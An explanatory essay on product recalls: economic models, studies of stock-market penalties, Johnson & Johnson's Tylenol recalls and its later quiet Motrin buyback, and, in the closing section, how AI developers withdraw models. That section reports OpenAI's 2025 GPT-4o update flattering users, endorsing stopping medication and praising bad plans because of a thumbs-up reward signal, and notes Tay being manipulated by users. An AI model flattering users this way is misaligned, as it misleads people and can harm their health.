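Sales lost to rivals raise the threshold. While a product is off the market, its customers try other brands and some never come back, so the company has to add that loss to *C*. If Johnson & Johnson had expected to lose another $50 million in profit this way, its threshold would have doubled to 8%. The loss is smaller if competitors stop selling as well, or if buyers become wary of the whole category. In the used-car market, for example, a recall lowers the wholesale price of the recalled models by about 10%, and other carmakers' vehicles lose value too.

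### Formal models of voluntary recall

Economists have modeled voluntary recalls since at least 1990, when Welling published *A Theory of Voluntary Recalls and Product Liability*. Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks, and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, shows that strict liability does not produce the right number of recalls, even though it makes a manufacturer pay for every injury, whether or not the company was careless.

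In Spier's model a manufacturer learns how dangerous its product is only after selling it. It offers to buy the product back if the risk is above some threshold, and owners accept if they value the offer more than continued use. The manufacturer offers too little, and too many people keep the product.

A small example shows why. Suppose each unit still in use will cause $10 of injuries on average, and the manufacturer must pay for all of them. Owners value keeping the product at anything from nothing to $20, spread evenly. The half who value it at less than $10 should give it up. But if the manufacturer offers $10 a unit, it pays out as much as it saves. It saves the most in total by offering $5, which only a quarter of owners accept, because it then saves $5 on each unit returned. Owners who value the product at between $5 and $10 keep using it, even though the injuries it causes cost more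 than it is worth to them.

The example assumes that owners ignore the danger because they expect compensation for any injury. People would not ignore cyanide for that reason, so Johnson & Johnson did not need to pay them much to give up a $3 bottle. The model fits better when the hazard is mild or the product is expensive to replace. Spier also finds that manufacturers have less incentive to design products safely when they can buy them back later.

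Heavier liability can even reduce the number of recalls. A recall may look like an admission that the product was defective, which may lead people already injured by the product to sue. The larger those claims, the more a company gains by keeping quiet, and the less it wants to research its products' risks. Johnson & Johnson was largely free of this problem in 1982. It denied responsibility for the seven deaths, and because a stranger had poisoned the capsules, recalling them was not an admission that the company had made them badly.

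A product's age also matters. In *Before It's Too Late*, Mao, Dong and Lee model a manufacturer that chooses how hard to investigate a possible defect and when to recall. They assume that sales follow a Bass diffusion curve, in which early buyers influence others and sales rise, peak and then decline. In the model, the company is more inclined to delay when it notices the defect early in the product's life, presumably because bad publicity would put most of its sales at risk. They also report support for the model in data from the car industry. Tylenol had been on sale for more than twenty years at the time of the poisonings, although the brand was still growing quickly.

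### How much more than its direct cost a recall takes

*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) used event studies to examine drug and car recalls, including 63 car recalls from 1975 to 1981. It found that shareholders lost far more than the companies spent on the recalls. *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) reports Jarrell and Peltzman's estimate of the loss as twelve times the direct cost.

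If the recall itself caused a loss of twelve times its cost, a $50 million recall would take $600 million off the company's value. The threshold in the Tylenol calculation would rise from 4% to 48%, and few companies would recall anything by choice. But a recall announcement usually also tells investors that the product is faulty, which they might have learned later anyway. An event study measures the reaction to both pieces of news together. The company can avoid only the part of the loss that comes from recalling, and no one knows how large that part is.

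The estimate is also disputed. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls, corrected problems in the data, and found little evidence of significant losses to shareholders.

Maloney notes that even a real loss from a recall might reflect lost goodwill among dealers and distributors rather than less trust from customers. He finds more direct evidence about customers in Coca-Cola's change of formula in 1985. The company's shares fell by more than 5% when it announced New Coke. It brought back the old drink within three months, and the shares regained about 2%, less than half of the initial fall. The premium that Coca-Cola could charge for its syrup shrank by about as much as the shares had fallen, so buyers had been paying for confidence that the drink would stay the same.

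Jovanovic uses the gap between stock-market losses and direct costs to work out what a reputation is worth. In his model, buyers pay in advance and cannot see how much effort a seller puts into quality. Effort makes defects rarer. When a defect does occur, the seller compensates its customers in full, at a cost *c*, and buyers conclude that it had been making little effort. Its value then drops to *k*, the cost of setting up a new firm with no track record. The longer it goes without another defect, the more buyers will pay and the more the firm is worth. If *v* is its current value, the effort it chooses is

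*x* = *v* − *k* + *c*

This equals the seller's loss from a defect, which is its reputation, *v* − *k*, plus the compensation. A firm with a good reputation therefore takes more care than a new one. Jovanovic fits the model to makers of transportation equipment from 1978 to 2007 and estimates that reputation accounted for 8.3% of their value. He also calculates that their losses from recalls were too small to make them careful enough, and he proposes a heavy tax on recalls and a subsidy for production.

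In Jovanovic's model, sellers have no choice about recalls, because every defect becomes public and the law makes them pay for it. But if a company can hide a defect, a tax on recalls gives it another reason to do so. When investors likewise punish a recall with a large fall in the share price, they encourage companies to build safer products but discourage them from recalling the unsafe ones already sold.

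### Whether investors reward a company for acting unprompted

Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) found in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* that share prices fell further when companies responded proactively than when they were passive. This contradicts the usual lesson of Tylenol, which implies that investors are gentler with companies that recall products early and on their own initiative. The study used recalls from 1996 to 2007 under the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household goods. Chen and his colleagues suggest that investors read swift action as a sign that the problem must be serious.

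Research on Chinese companies found the reverse, with larger losses after passive recalls. Venkatesh Shankar and Yan Liu of Texas A&M University (2017) also found that a company's shares did better in the long run after a recall if it had started the recall voluntarily, advertised its brand and worked hard to put things right for customers. Advertising special offers made the long-run loss worse. Johnson & Johnson did something similar in 1982 when it gave away 80 million coupons, but Tylenol still recovered.

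Part of the disagreement may come from when investors learn the news. Suppose the same defect will eventually take 4% off the value of each of two companies. One announces a recall without warning, and its shares fall 4% that day. The other resists while regulators investigate and newspapers report complaints, so its shares have already fallen by 3% when it agrees to a recall, and they lose only another 1% on the announcement. A short event study would suggest that investors penalized the first company four times as heavily, although both lost the same amount. Long-run returns are less exposed to this error, but they are also less precise because so much else affects a share price over months or years.

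Studies that measure delay directly tend to favor recalling quickly. *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2017) examined investigations of possible safety defects in cars. Manufacturers took longer to recall when the problem was more severe, and their share prices fell more when they took longer. The delay on severe problems is worrying, though some of it may be innocent, since an engineer might need more time to understand a complicated brake failure than a loose trim panel. But a company also has more to lose by admitting a severe fault.

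The most detailed figures on delay come from Ujjal Mukherjee, George Ball and two colleagues, who studied 2,144 medical device recalls by 50 public companies between 2002 and 2015. The University of Illinois News Bureau reports in *CEO stock ownership affects medical device recall timing* that waiting another three weeks to start a recall nearly doubled the average stock-market penalty. The effect was concentrated in high-severity recalls, and delay made no significant difference in low-severity ones. The Tylenol capsules clearly belonged in the severe group, so this is some of the best support for what Burke did.

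The word "voluntary" complicates all these comparisons. George Ball writes in *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up* (The Conversation) that companies issue nearly all medical recalls voluntarily. But that label includes recalls that the FDA recommended, so a researcher who relies on it would group a company that acted the day it found a fault with one that agreed to a recall after months of telephone calls from the agency.

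### Waiting for a rival to go first

In a crowded industry, a company can also choose whether to be the first to recall. Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues examined 3,117 car recalls over 48 years in *Hiding in the Herd* (2022). They found that 73% came in clusters, which typically formed after 16 days without a recall. On average, a cluster lasted 34 days and 7.6 recalls followed the leading one. They also found that the stock-market penalty was as much as 67% larger for the leading recall than for those that followed.

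The unadjusted averages are further apart. From the day before a recall to five days after it, the leader's shares lost 0.89% relative to the market and a follower's lost 0.22%. For the average company in the sample, worth about $30 billion, those losses equal roughly $270 million for a leader and $65 million for a follower.

Mukherjee and colleagues built a model of two companies that both know they have a faulty product. In each period, a company can recall now or pay the cost of keeping the product on sale for one more period and hope that its rival acts first. Once one company recalls, the other should do so immediately, while attention is still on the leader. Until then, if the two penalties stay constant and the next period is the last chance to wait, a company should hold out as long as

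cost of waiting < *r* × (penalty for leading − penalty for following)

where *r* is the chance that the rival recalls during that period. Suppose the rival has a 10% chance of recalling in the next two weeks. Following would save about $200 million, so the company gains by waiting unless two more weeks on sale would cost it more than $20 million. Its rival can make the same calculation, and both may keep selling a product that either would recall if the other went first.

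The share of recalls in clusters may overstate how common this is. The 3,117 recalls over 48 years averaged one every five or six days, so many would fall close together by coincidence. To account for that, the researchers used a Hawkes process, a statistical model that estimates how far each event raises the chance of another soon afterwards. In a separate check, a recall by another company raised the chance that a given car model would be recalled five days later by about 8% of its usual level, and the effect disappeared after about two weeks.

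The stronger evidence of deliberate timing is that most followers recalled cars for unrelated faults, some of which they had perhaps known about for a while. Of the 71 clusters that began with a brake recall, only 23 included a later recall for brakes. For lighting, seats and air bags, no cluster contained a second recall of the same kind of part. This makes it less likely that the recalls came together because a supplier had sold the same bad part to several carmakers.

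Even the leaders' losses faded quickly. Over a window ending 30 days after the recall, losses averaged 0.05% for leaders and 0.03% for followers, neither distinguishable from zero. If a typical car recall costs shareholders almost nothing after a month, that is hard to reconcile with the lasting damage to reputation that Jarrell and Peltzman described. It also suggests that managers who delay a recall to avoid a bad week on the stock market protect very little shareholder value. But most car recalls are routine, and the Tylenol deaths cut Johnson & Johnson's share price by 15% in a few days.

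Kumar, Steven and Guntuka (2025), in *Recall Campaign Timing*, found mixed effects of timing in American car recalls from 2010 to 2015. A company gained by recalling after its competitors, though each extra delay helped less. But when they looked at sales as well as share prices, they also found advantages in recalling first. Buyers may respect a company that moves early even if investors do not. Companies were also hurt when they took a long time to offer owners a repair after announcing the defect.

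Johnson & Johnson could not have made its recall less conspicuous by following competitors' recalls, because the poisoner had chosen its brand and no competitor had a reason to recall first.

### The managers who decide

The people who decide on a recall have their own interests and habits, which the inequality leaves out by treating the company as a single, careful decision-maker. Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018), in *The decision to recall*, interviewed regulators and people in the medical device industry to find out what might influence these decisions. They then ran an experiment with 167 managers at a Fortune 500 device company, varying the facts of a possible recall. They repeated it with 614 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

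Managers were less likely to recall a device if a physician could spot the defect before using it, and more likely if they themselves understood what had caused it. A further study with 372 online participants examined why. When physicians could detect a defect, participants' views of both the likely harm and the cost of a recall changed, and harm had the stronger influence on the decision. Understanding the cause of a defect affected the decision partly by changing how costly a recall seemed. A manager who knows what went wrong can probably tell which units to take back and how to fix them.

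Relying on physicians to notice a fault is reasonable up to a point, since a visible fault is less dangerous than a hidden one, but a busy doctor may still miss it. Waiting to recall a product until the cause is understood is more troubling, because a fault that nobody can explain may be more dangerous, and the company is delaying when it knows least about the risk.

By these two measures, the Tylenol recall was easy. Buyers could not see the cyanide, and within a few days the company had good evidence of how it got into the capsules. Pepsi's managers faced the opposite situation in 1993, since anyone could find a syringe by pouring the drink into a glass.

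Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), reviewing research on recalls, note an argument that some managers suppress voluntary recalls because they fear looking incompetent and damaging their job prospects. A recall forced by a regulator is safer for managers in this respect, because they can say they had no choice. A manager may therefore want to avoid an early recall even when it could benefit the company.

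Giving executives shares, which is meant to align their interests with the company's, seemed to do harm in the device study that Mukherjee and Ball worked on. A 2% increase in the percentage of shares that the chief executive owned went with a 26-day delay in starting a recall. Since three weeks' delay nearly doubled the penalty for severe faults, these executives appear to have been losing money on their own holdings. They may have disliked a certain loss today more than a larger one that might never come. Or companies with large executive shareholdings, often run by their founders, may have been slower for other reasons, such as having smaller safety departments.

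*Product Recall Decisions in Medical Device Supply Chains* (2018) identifies conditions under which managers overreact and others under which they underreact. Ball, Shah and Donohue give Toyota as a possible example of an unnecessary recall. Toyota first denied that its cars had a fault that made them accelerate, then recalled almost ten million vehicles between 2008 and 2010 under pressure from customers, regulators and the press.

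### Which recalls people remember

Research supports recalling quickly when the hazard is severe, but it does not show that a company that recalls quickly and generously will recover its money, which is the lesson people usually draw from Tylenol. Investors have often marked down a company's shares further for recalling unprompted or for being the first to recall. How much those companies recovered depended on factors outside the recall, such as how easily customers could find a substitute.

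The belief rests partly on a biased sample. Tylenol became a famous case because it recovered. If the brand had died in 1983, as advertising experts predicted, business schools might now teach the recall as a costly overreaction, or not teach it at all. Gao, Xie and colleagues mention that shares in Cochlear, which makes hearing implants, promptly fell 20% after a voluntary recall, and that shares in Boston Scientific fell 13% after it recalled implantable defibrillators in 2010. These are only the immediate falls, and the shares may have recovered later. But both companies acted much as admirers of Tylenol would recommend, and few people outside their industry talk about their recalls.

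Studies of recalls can miss the companies that recalls hurt most. Jovanovic notes that a recall often leads to the takeover of the company. Stock-market studies can include only companies with traded shares, and long-run studies lose track of those that go bankrupt or are bought by a competitor. A small private firm with one product, which a recall could ruin in a month, never enters the data. Johnson & Johnson, by contrast, was a large, publicly traded company with many products.

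The research also misses companies that discover a defect, say nothing and never have to act, because they leave no recall to study. This matters most for the findings on delay. Every slow recall in the device data comes from a company that waited and eventually had to act, so the sample excludes companies for which waiting worked. Waiting three weeks may nearly double the penalty for companies that eventually recall, yet still be profitable on average across all companies that discover a defect.

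## 2008 to 2026: Johnson & Johnson's later recalls and the revision of the 1982 story

Research on recalls rarely covers companies that find a defect and stay quiet about it. McNeil tried to deal with a defect quietly in 2009, and Congress later obtained the company's emails. The episode is also a test of the most popular explanation for the 1982 recall, Johnson & Johnson's Credo, which puts customers first and shareholders last. In 2009 McNeil still belonged to Johnson & Johnson, made medicines at Fort Washington and worked under the Credo. If the Credo explains what the company did in 1982, it should have made some difference when McNeil's products went wrong again.

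### The musty smell

In May 2008 customers began to complain that Tylenol Arthritis Relief caplets smelled musty. In its inspection report on McNeil's plant in Las Piedras, Puerto Rico, the FDA (2010) counted more than 200 such complaints, plus at least 39 about Extra-Strength Tylenol. By September 2008 McNeil had examined samples and confirmed the smell. It found no sign of microbes and did not test for chemicals, although more than eight of the complaints mentioned stomach trouble. McNeil started a form to notify management but never finished it or sent it to the site's head of quality. It began a formal investigation a year later, on 17 September 2009, and alerted the FDA the next day.

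The smell came from tribromoanisole, a chemical linked to treated wooden pallets. It had apparently leached into packaging material carried on them. McNeil began a recall in November or December 2009 (officials gave both dates) and widened it in January 2010. Some customers had suffered nausea, vomiting or diarrhea, though the FDA did not believe the chemical caused serious illness. Deborah Autor, the agency's head of drug compliance, told reporters that "McNeil should have acted faster," according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA scolds maker of Tylenol for foot-dragging in recall*.

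The FDA also blamed the parent company. In its warning letter, quoted in Fierce Pharma's *FDA cites botches in Tylenol odor probe*, the agency said Johnson & Johnson had known of its doubts about the investigation and the size of the recall and had not resolved them. In February 2010 the FDA summoned Johnson & Johnson's senior executives to a meeting and asked whether McNeil's culture supported good quality control.

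At least in the first year, McNeil does not seem to have considered a recall. The complaints never reached the people who would have had to decide on one. In 1982, by contrast, Johnson & Johnson's leaders knew about the deaths because a newspaper reporter telephoned headquarters the morning after they occurred.

### Buying back the Motrin

McNeil did make a deliberate decision about Motrin, its brand of the painkiller ibuprofen. On 20 November 2008 its laboratory found that caplets from one lot, sold in vials of eight, did not dissolve properly. Tests in December found the same fault in a second lot. A customer might get relief late, or get less of the drug than the label stated. McNeil reported the first failure to the FDA within a week, then spent months checking how much of the product was still on sale, mostly in gas stations and convenience stores.

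On 23 March 2009 McNeil told the FDA that it had hired a contractor to carry out an "in-store assessment". Nine days later it instructed the contractor to buy every vial and tell shop staff nothing about the product. Buyers had visited 250 stores by 16 April, but McNeil did not tell the FDA that it was buying the stock until 21 April. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Sues Johnson & Johnson Over "Phantom Recall" of Defective Motrin* (2011) quotes one set of instructions, which required buyers to act like regular customers and forbade any mention of a recall. If anyone asked, they were to say that their employer was checking the product's distribution.

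The company's executives were unusually frank about the reasons in their emails. *Johnson & Johnson's Recall of Children's Tylenol and Other Children's Medicines* (2011), the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's transcript of a September 2010 hearing, includes one McNeil executive's remark that "We are just trying to prevent a recall and a lot of expended dollars." Another called the plan a major win because "it limits the press that will be seen". Peter Luther, McNeil's president, wrote in May 2009 that he hoped the work would not double the company's costs, given its finances, and told colleagues to get on with it. Elijah Cummings, a member of the committee, said the operation covered more than 4,000 convenience stores in over 40 states.

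It ended because one of the buyers in Oregon became uneasy and told the state's pharmacy board in July 2009. The board told the FDA, which told McNeil to carry out a real recall. Joshua Sharfstein, the FDA's principal deputy commissioner, dated that recall to early August 2009 in *Statement of Joshua M. Sharfstein, M.D* (2010), but Oregon's lawyers dated it to February 2010. Sharfstein's date is more likely for the vials, since the FDA's inspection report of January 2010 already listed both lots as recalled. In the same report, the FDA criticized McNeil for taking no action on one lot of 24-caplet bottles made from the same batch of material. Oregon's lawyers may have been dating a later recall that included those bottles.

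The FDA shares some of the blame. It had known about the defect since November 2008 and about the purchases since April, and Sharfstein conceded that it should have demanded a recall sooner. In another email, a McNeil employee wrote that the agency was "really bending the rules" for the company, and a further email described a local FDA director as "sticking her neck out" while her superior in Washington favored a recall. The McNeil employees were describing their own dealings with a regulator and may have exaggerated how friendly it was. Sharfstein thought the episode would not have happened if the agency had had the power to order a recall. Darrell Issa, the committee's senior Republican, asked what good that power would do an agency that had gone along with a silent recall.

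William Weldon, Johnson & Johnson's chief executive, told the committee that the caplets had not endangered anyone and that buying them seemed a quick way to get them off the market. He said McNeil had also written to its retail customers in May. He admitted that failing to tell the FDA about the first purchases was a mistake. Colleen Goggins, who ran the consumer division, denied any intent to deceive the agency but agreed that McNeil should have been more open with the shops.

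Weldon was probably right about the danger, but secrecy defeated part of the purpose of a recall, because shoppers who had already bought Motrin could not learn from the contractors that it was faulty. In Oregon alone, 787 vials remained unaccounted for.

### The children's medicines

The FDA inspected McNeil's Fort Washington plant from 19 to 30 April 2010. By the end of the inspection, McNeil had stopped making liquid medicines there and announced a recall of 43 products for infants and children, including Tylenol, Motrin, Zyrtec and Benadryl. Edolphus Towns, the House committee's chairman, put the total at more than 135 million bottles, over four times as many as in 1982, and called the recall the largest of children's medicine in history.

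Inspectors found thick dust and grime on equipment, a hole in the ceiling and pipes covered in duct tape, according to CHEManager's *Grime, Dust and Duct Tape Found at J&J Plant*. More seriously, the FDA (2010) reported that managers had approved raw materials from lots with known bacterial contamination and used them in children's Tylenol. Some batches of infants' drops contained too much acetaminophen because the drug had become concentrated toward the end of the production run. McNeil rejected those batches but did not extend its investigation to others that it had made after the same process change and shipped. It also did not draw up a plan to fix the cause of dark specks and other foreign material after 46 complaints.

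Weldon described the recall to the committee much as admirers describe the one in 1982. He said the company had recalled every children's liquid made at the plant, even though its doctors and the FDA agreed that the risk was remote, because "it was the right thing to do for patients". The recall was broad, but McNeil announced it while four FDA investigators were in the building, after the agency had sent it a warning letter in January and summoned its parent company in February. The FDA could not order a recall, but it could publish its findings, and it released the inspection report four days after the announcement.

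The FDA then examined more than 2,400 reports of illness that mentioned the recalled products. Sharfstein said that, overall, the investigation did not establish a direct link between any of the products and a serious injury or death.

### Fines and lost sales

In March 2011 the FDA announced a consent decree, a court order agreed to by both sides, against McNeil and two of its officers (FDA, 2011). The decree barred the company from making drugs at Fort Washington until the agency was satisfied with the plant, which McNeil had already closed.

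Four years later McNeil pleaded guilty to one federal charge of shipping adulterated medicine. It agreed to a $20 million fine and forfeited another $5 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *McNeil-PPC Inc. Pleads Guilty*. According to the charge, a customer complained in May 2009 of black specks in infants' Tylenol. McNeil identified particles rich in nickel and chromium but did not start a plan to correct the problem. It found metal in other bottles too, and in 2010 it gave inspectors a list of 30 batches in which it had recorded particles.

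McNeil Consumer Healthcare (2015) described its offense as "the inadequate filing of required documents during the manufacturing process" and said it had not made the recalls because of any risk to health. The claim about health has some support, since the law treats a drug as adulterated if the maker broke manufacturing rules, whether or not the drug itself is faulty. But the description understates the offense, because the missing documents were plans for keeping metal out of medicine for babies.

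States also sued. A trial judge dismissed Oregon's Motrin suit, but an appeals court ruled in 2015 that a company can break the state's consumer law by concealing a known risk that its product is defective, according to Willamette Law Online's *State ex rel Rosenblum v. Johnson & Johnson* (2015). Johnson & Johnson settled the case in May 2017 for $406,100 plus interest and legal costs, Mealey's (2017) reports. That month it also agreed to pay $33 million to 42 other states and the District of Columbia over medicines sold from 2009 to 2011. The Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia said McNeil had failed to take adequate action to recall them. The settlement barred McNeil from advertising, in the year after a serious recall, that its plants met federal standards.

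These penalties total about $58 million. The Pharma Letter's *US FDA, Justice Department take action against Johnson & Johnson McNeil unit* (2011) estimated that the recalls cost the company around $900 million in sales in 2010 alone. Only part of that would have been profit, but the lost sales almost certainly cost the company far more than the penalties did. In hindsight, McNeil's caution about money in 2009 looks like a poor financial decision, although most of the lost sales came from the plant closure and the recall of children's medicines, which a prompt recall of Motrin would not have prevented.

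### Talc

Johnson's Baby Powder, unlike Tylenol, carried the company's own name. Tens of thousands of people have sued, saying the talc in it gave them ovarian cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos. Talc and asbestos can occur in the same rock. Reuters reported in 2018 that some of the company's tests between 1971 and the early 2000s had found small amounts of asbestos. The company called the report misleading and has always said its talc was safe and free of asbestos.

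Johnson & Johnson recalled one lot of its talc powder, about 33,000 bottles, in October 2019 after an FDA test found traces of asbestos in one bottle. The company later said its own tests had found none. In May 2020 it announced that it would stop selling talc powder in the United States and Canada, blaming falling demand and misinformation about safety. Shops could sell their remaining stock. Sales in the rest of the world ended in 2023.

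The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed talc as "probably carcinogenic" in 2024, but scientists still dispute how much, if any, of the ovarian cancer among users it caused. Juries have reached opposite verdicts. Johnson & Johnson kept a talc product on sale through decades of argument about its safety, and ended sales for what it said were commercial reasons. Given the scientific dispute and the split verdicts, this does not prove that the company knowingly sold a deadly product.

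### The Credo as an explanation

| Product | Origin of the problem | Known harm | From first sign to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol capsules, 1982 | Poisoner, probably outside the company | Seven deaths | Six days |
| Musty Tylenol | Pallets in McNeil's supply chain | Temporary stomach illness | About 18 months |
| Motrin vials | McNeil's manufacturing | Weak or late pain relief | Almost nine months |
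| Children's liquids | McNeil's manufacturing | No serious injury established | About a year |
| Talc powder | Disputed | Disputed | No general recall |

The Credo applied to every case in the table, so it cannot by itself explain why the first was so different. But the comparison is not a fair test, because the danger was also much greater in 1982. A company can sincerely put customers first and still take longer to respond to a smell than to cyanide. Nothing in the Motrin emails suggests that McNeil would have kept selling capsules that killed people.

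Other differences favored a quick recall in 1982. The culprit that year was an outsider, whereas a recall of Motrin or the children's liquids drew attention to the company's own factories. The later harms were also harder to trace than cyanide. Few people whose headache lingers will suspect a slow-dissolving caplet, and a cancer that appears decades after someone used a powder is very hard to link to it. McNeil could therefore expect to lose little by leaving the Motrin on sale, so even a modest recall looked expensive by comparison.

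Press attention may have mattered as much. In 1982 every television network was covering the deaths before the company had recalled more than one lot, so it could not have kept the problem quiet. In 2009 the company was able to keep its problem quiet, and at least one executive counted that as an advantage of the plan.

A defender of the Credo could answer that the document works only when senior managers take it seriously. Burke had spent years making his managers argue about it, and he had retired long before 2008. Cummings cited a *Fortune* article that blamed cost-cutting for the decline in McNeil's quality control and dated the decline to 2002, the year Weldon took over. Weldon denied this, saying that spending on quality had been flat or rising between 2006 and 2009 and that staff numbers had not fallen. Neither side gave the committee enough evidence to settle the question.

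If the defense is right, the 1982 recall owed more to Burke and his colleagues than to the Credo. The case would then be a poor guide to what another company with an admirable statement of values will do, or even to what the same company will do under its next chief executive.

### How the recall became a lesson

Praise for Johnson & Johnson began during the recall. On 11 October 1982 Jerry Knight wrote in the Washington Post that the company had shown how a big business ought to handle a disaster. Harvard Business School published a teaching case on the company's philosophy the following year. Lawrence Foster, who ran Johnson & Johnson's public relations, wrote that the company's Credo had guided the recall. David Clare, the company's president, said that the Credo had helped more than any crisis plan.

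These men knew what had happened in the room, so their accounts deserve some weight, but they were also promoting the company. Moore's early account doesn't mention the Credo. Later accounts may have exaggerated its role, or Moore may just have been more interested in market share.

Public relations advisers could also cite the story as proof that candor benefits a company, and teachers of business ethics had a rare example of a company that did the right thing and got its customers back. By 2010 members of Congress were using the story against Johnson & Johnson. Cummings reminded Weldon that the company had won praise for its recall "when lives were on the line" and said that recent events "could not be more different".

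Critics object mainly to what the familiar account omits. O'Dwyer's published its attack in 2013 in response to a New York Times obituary of Foster, and complained that shops had acted before the company did. The familiar account also tends to leave out the initial recall, which covered a single lot, as well as Chicago's ban and the FDA's warnings. It usually ends with Tylenol's recovery in 1983, before unsealed capsules in a sealed box killed Diane Elsroth. With these events included, the company looks more like one of several parties responding to the same emergency, though the national recall was no less real or expensive.

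Recent coverage still contains errors. ABC News' *Idaho case may be connected to the 1982 Tylenol murders, officials say* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the murders led to child safety caps, but Congress had already required those caps in a 1970 law. The poisonings led to tamper-evident seals.

### Who poisoned the capsules, and where

Scott Bartz, a former Johnson & Johnson employee, made a more serious challenge in *The Tylenol Mafia* (2011). He argued that someone poisoned the capsules in the distribution system before they reached the shops, and that the company and investigators steered the public away from this possibility. The FDA's laboratory work makes poisoning at the factories unlikely but does not rule out poisoning at a warehouse near Chicago. But nobody has produced direct evidence that this happened, and Bartz's claim of a cover-up needs much more support than a gap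 in the official account.

Where the tampering happened matters to Johnson & Johnson's reputation because the company had no control over a poisoner in a shop, but tampering in a warehouse might have exposed poor security in a system that it used and could have inspected. The victims' families sued, and the company settled with them in 1991 on undisclosed terms, shortly before a trial, so no jury weighed the evidence about the location.

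Netflix released the documentary series *Cold Case: The Tylenol Murders* on 26 May 2025. It includes an interview with James Lewis, long the main suspect, and presents several theories, including doubts about the company's account. Lewis had sent Johnson & Johnson a letter demanding $1 million to "stop the killing" and served more than twelve years in prison for it. After his arrest, he described in detail to investigators how the killer might have worked. He always denied the murders, and prosecutors never charged him with them. He died in 2023. Another early suspect, a dockhand named Roger Arnold, died in 2008, and Sportskeeda reports that DNA testing ruled him out two years later.

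On 23 September 2026 the sheriff's office in Ada County, Idaho, named a new possible suspect, Mathew Francis Betkouski. He was found dead in a Boise church in 1982 after poisoning himself with cyanide there, and authorities buried him without knowing his name, CBS News reports in *Boise's "Unknown Wanderer" is identified after 43 years* (2026). An engraved key found with the body led detectives to a street in Jacksonville, Florida, where a property owner had disappeared that year. Photographs and DNA confirmed that the body was Betkouski's.

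Betkouski had worked in drugstores. People who knew him told investigators that he was volatile and fascinated by the idea of a perfect crime, and that he had once described cyanide as a way to kill without detection. Photographs show that he was in the Chicago area a year before the murders.

The evidence against a link is at least as strong. ABC News reports that Betkouski never lived in or near Chicago, and detectives do not know whether he went back in 1982. The cyanide in his desk appeared to be homemade and was a different compound from the one in the capsules. He could have used two kinds, but nothing made public so far shows that he ever handled a poisoned bottle.

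Chicago police said they were in contact with the Idaho investigators but would not say whether they considered Betkouski a suspect. The case remains open, and nobody has ever been charged with murder.

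## 2025 and 2026: AI developers taking back released models

### How a developer withdraws a model

Johnson & Johnson had to get millions of bottles back from shops and homes when it recalled its capsules in 1982. An AI developer often has nothing to collect. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs on computers they own or rent. A customer who types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, sends it to those computers and receives only the answer. If the company directs all questions to a different model, nobody can use the old one any more.

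A rollback replaces a released model with an earlier version. It can be very fast if the developer has kept the earlier version and has enough computers to run it for all users. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took about 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Anthropic shut off two of its Claude models within hours in June 2026.

An AI developer can also change a released model's behavior without replacing the model, whereas a drug maker can't alter capsules it has already sold. The developer can rewrite the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) or add a classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks certain requests or answers).

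Withdrawing a hosted model reaches every user, which drug recalls rarely do. One of the Sudafed victims in 1991 took a poisoned capsule after a widely reported national recall. But a withdrawal does not undo what a model has already produced, such as advice a user has followed or code a user has saved.

A developer can also withdraw a model without telling anyone. To retrieve its faulty Motrin quietly in 2009, McNeil had to send contractors into thousands of shops, and one of them alerted the authorities. An AI company could replace a faulty model overnight, and customers who noticed a difference would struggle to prove it. There may therefore have been more withdrawals than the known ones.

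None of this works for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. They can delete their own copy and release a corrected version, but other people can still use and duplicate the copies they have. Withdrawing an open-weight model therefore removes very little of the risk, and its developer has hardly any financial reason to try, even if the model is doing a lot of harm.

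Developers have been taking back hosted products for at least a decade. Microsoft released its chatbot Tay in 2016 and shut it down the same day because users had manipulated it into producing offensive messages. Google later stopped its image generator from making pictures of people and took months to fix it (Information Matters, *Ship It Then Apologize*, 2026).

### April 2025: OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o

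On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, a behavior AI researchers call sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that it praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick, endorsed someone's decision to stop taking medication and insisted that another person was a divine messenger.

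OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes answers, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

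The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's pre-release evaluations did not measure sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable numbers and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

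The A/B result makes this defect unusual, because many people enjoy flattery even when they recognize it, whereas nobody would knowingly have wanted a poisoned capsule. A company that relies on what customers say they like will have trouble detecting such a fault and may lose some goodwill by fixing it.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that users, AI experts and former executives soon complained in public. OpenAI had been monitoring usage and feedback, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began returning everyone to the previous version of GPT-4o, and finished about a day later.

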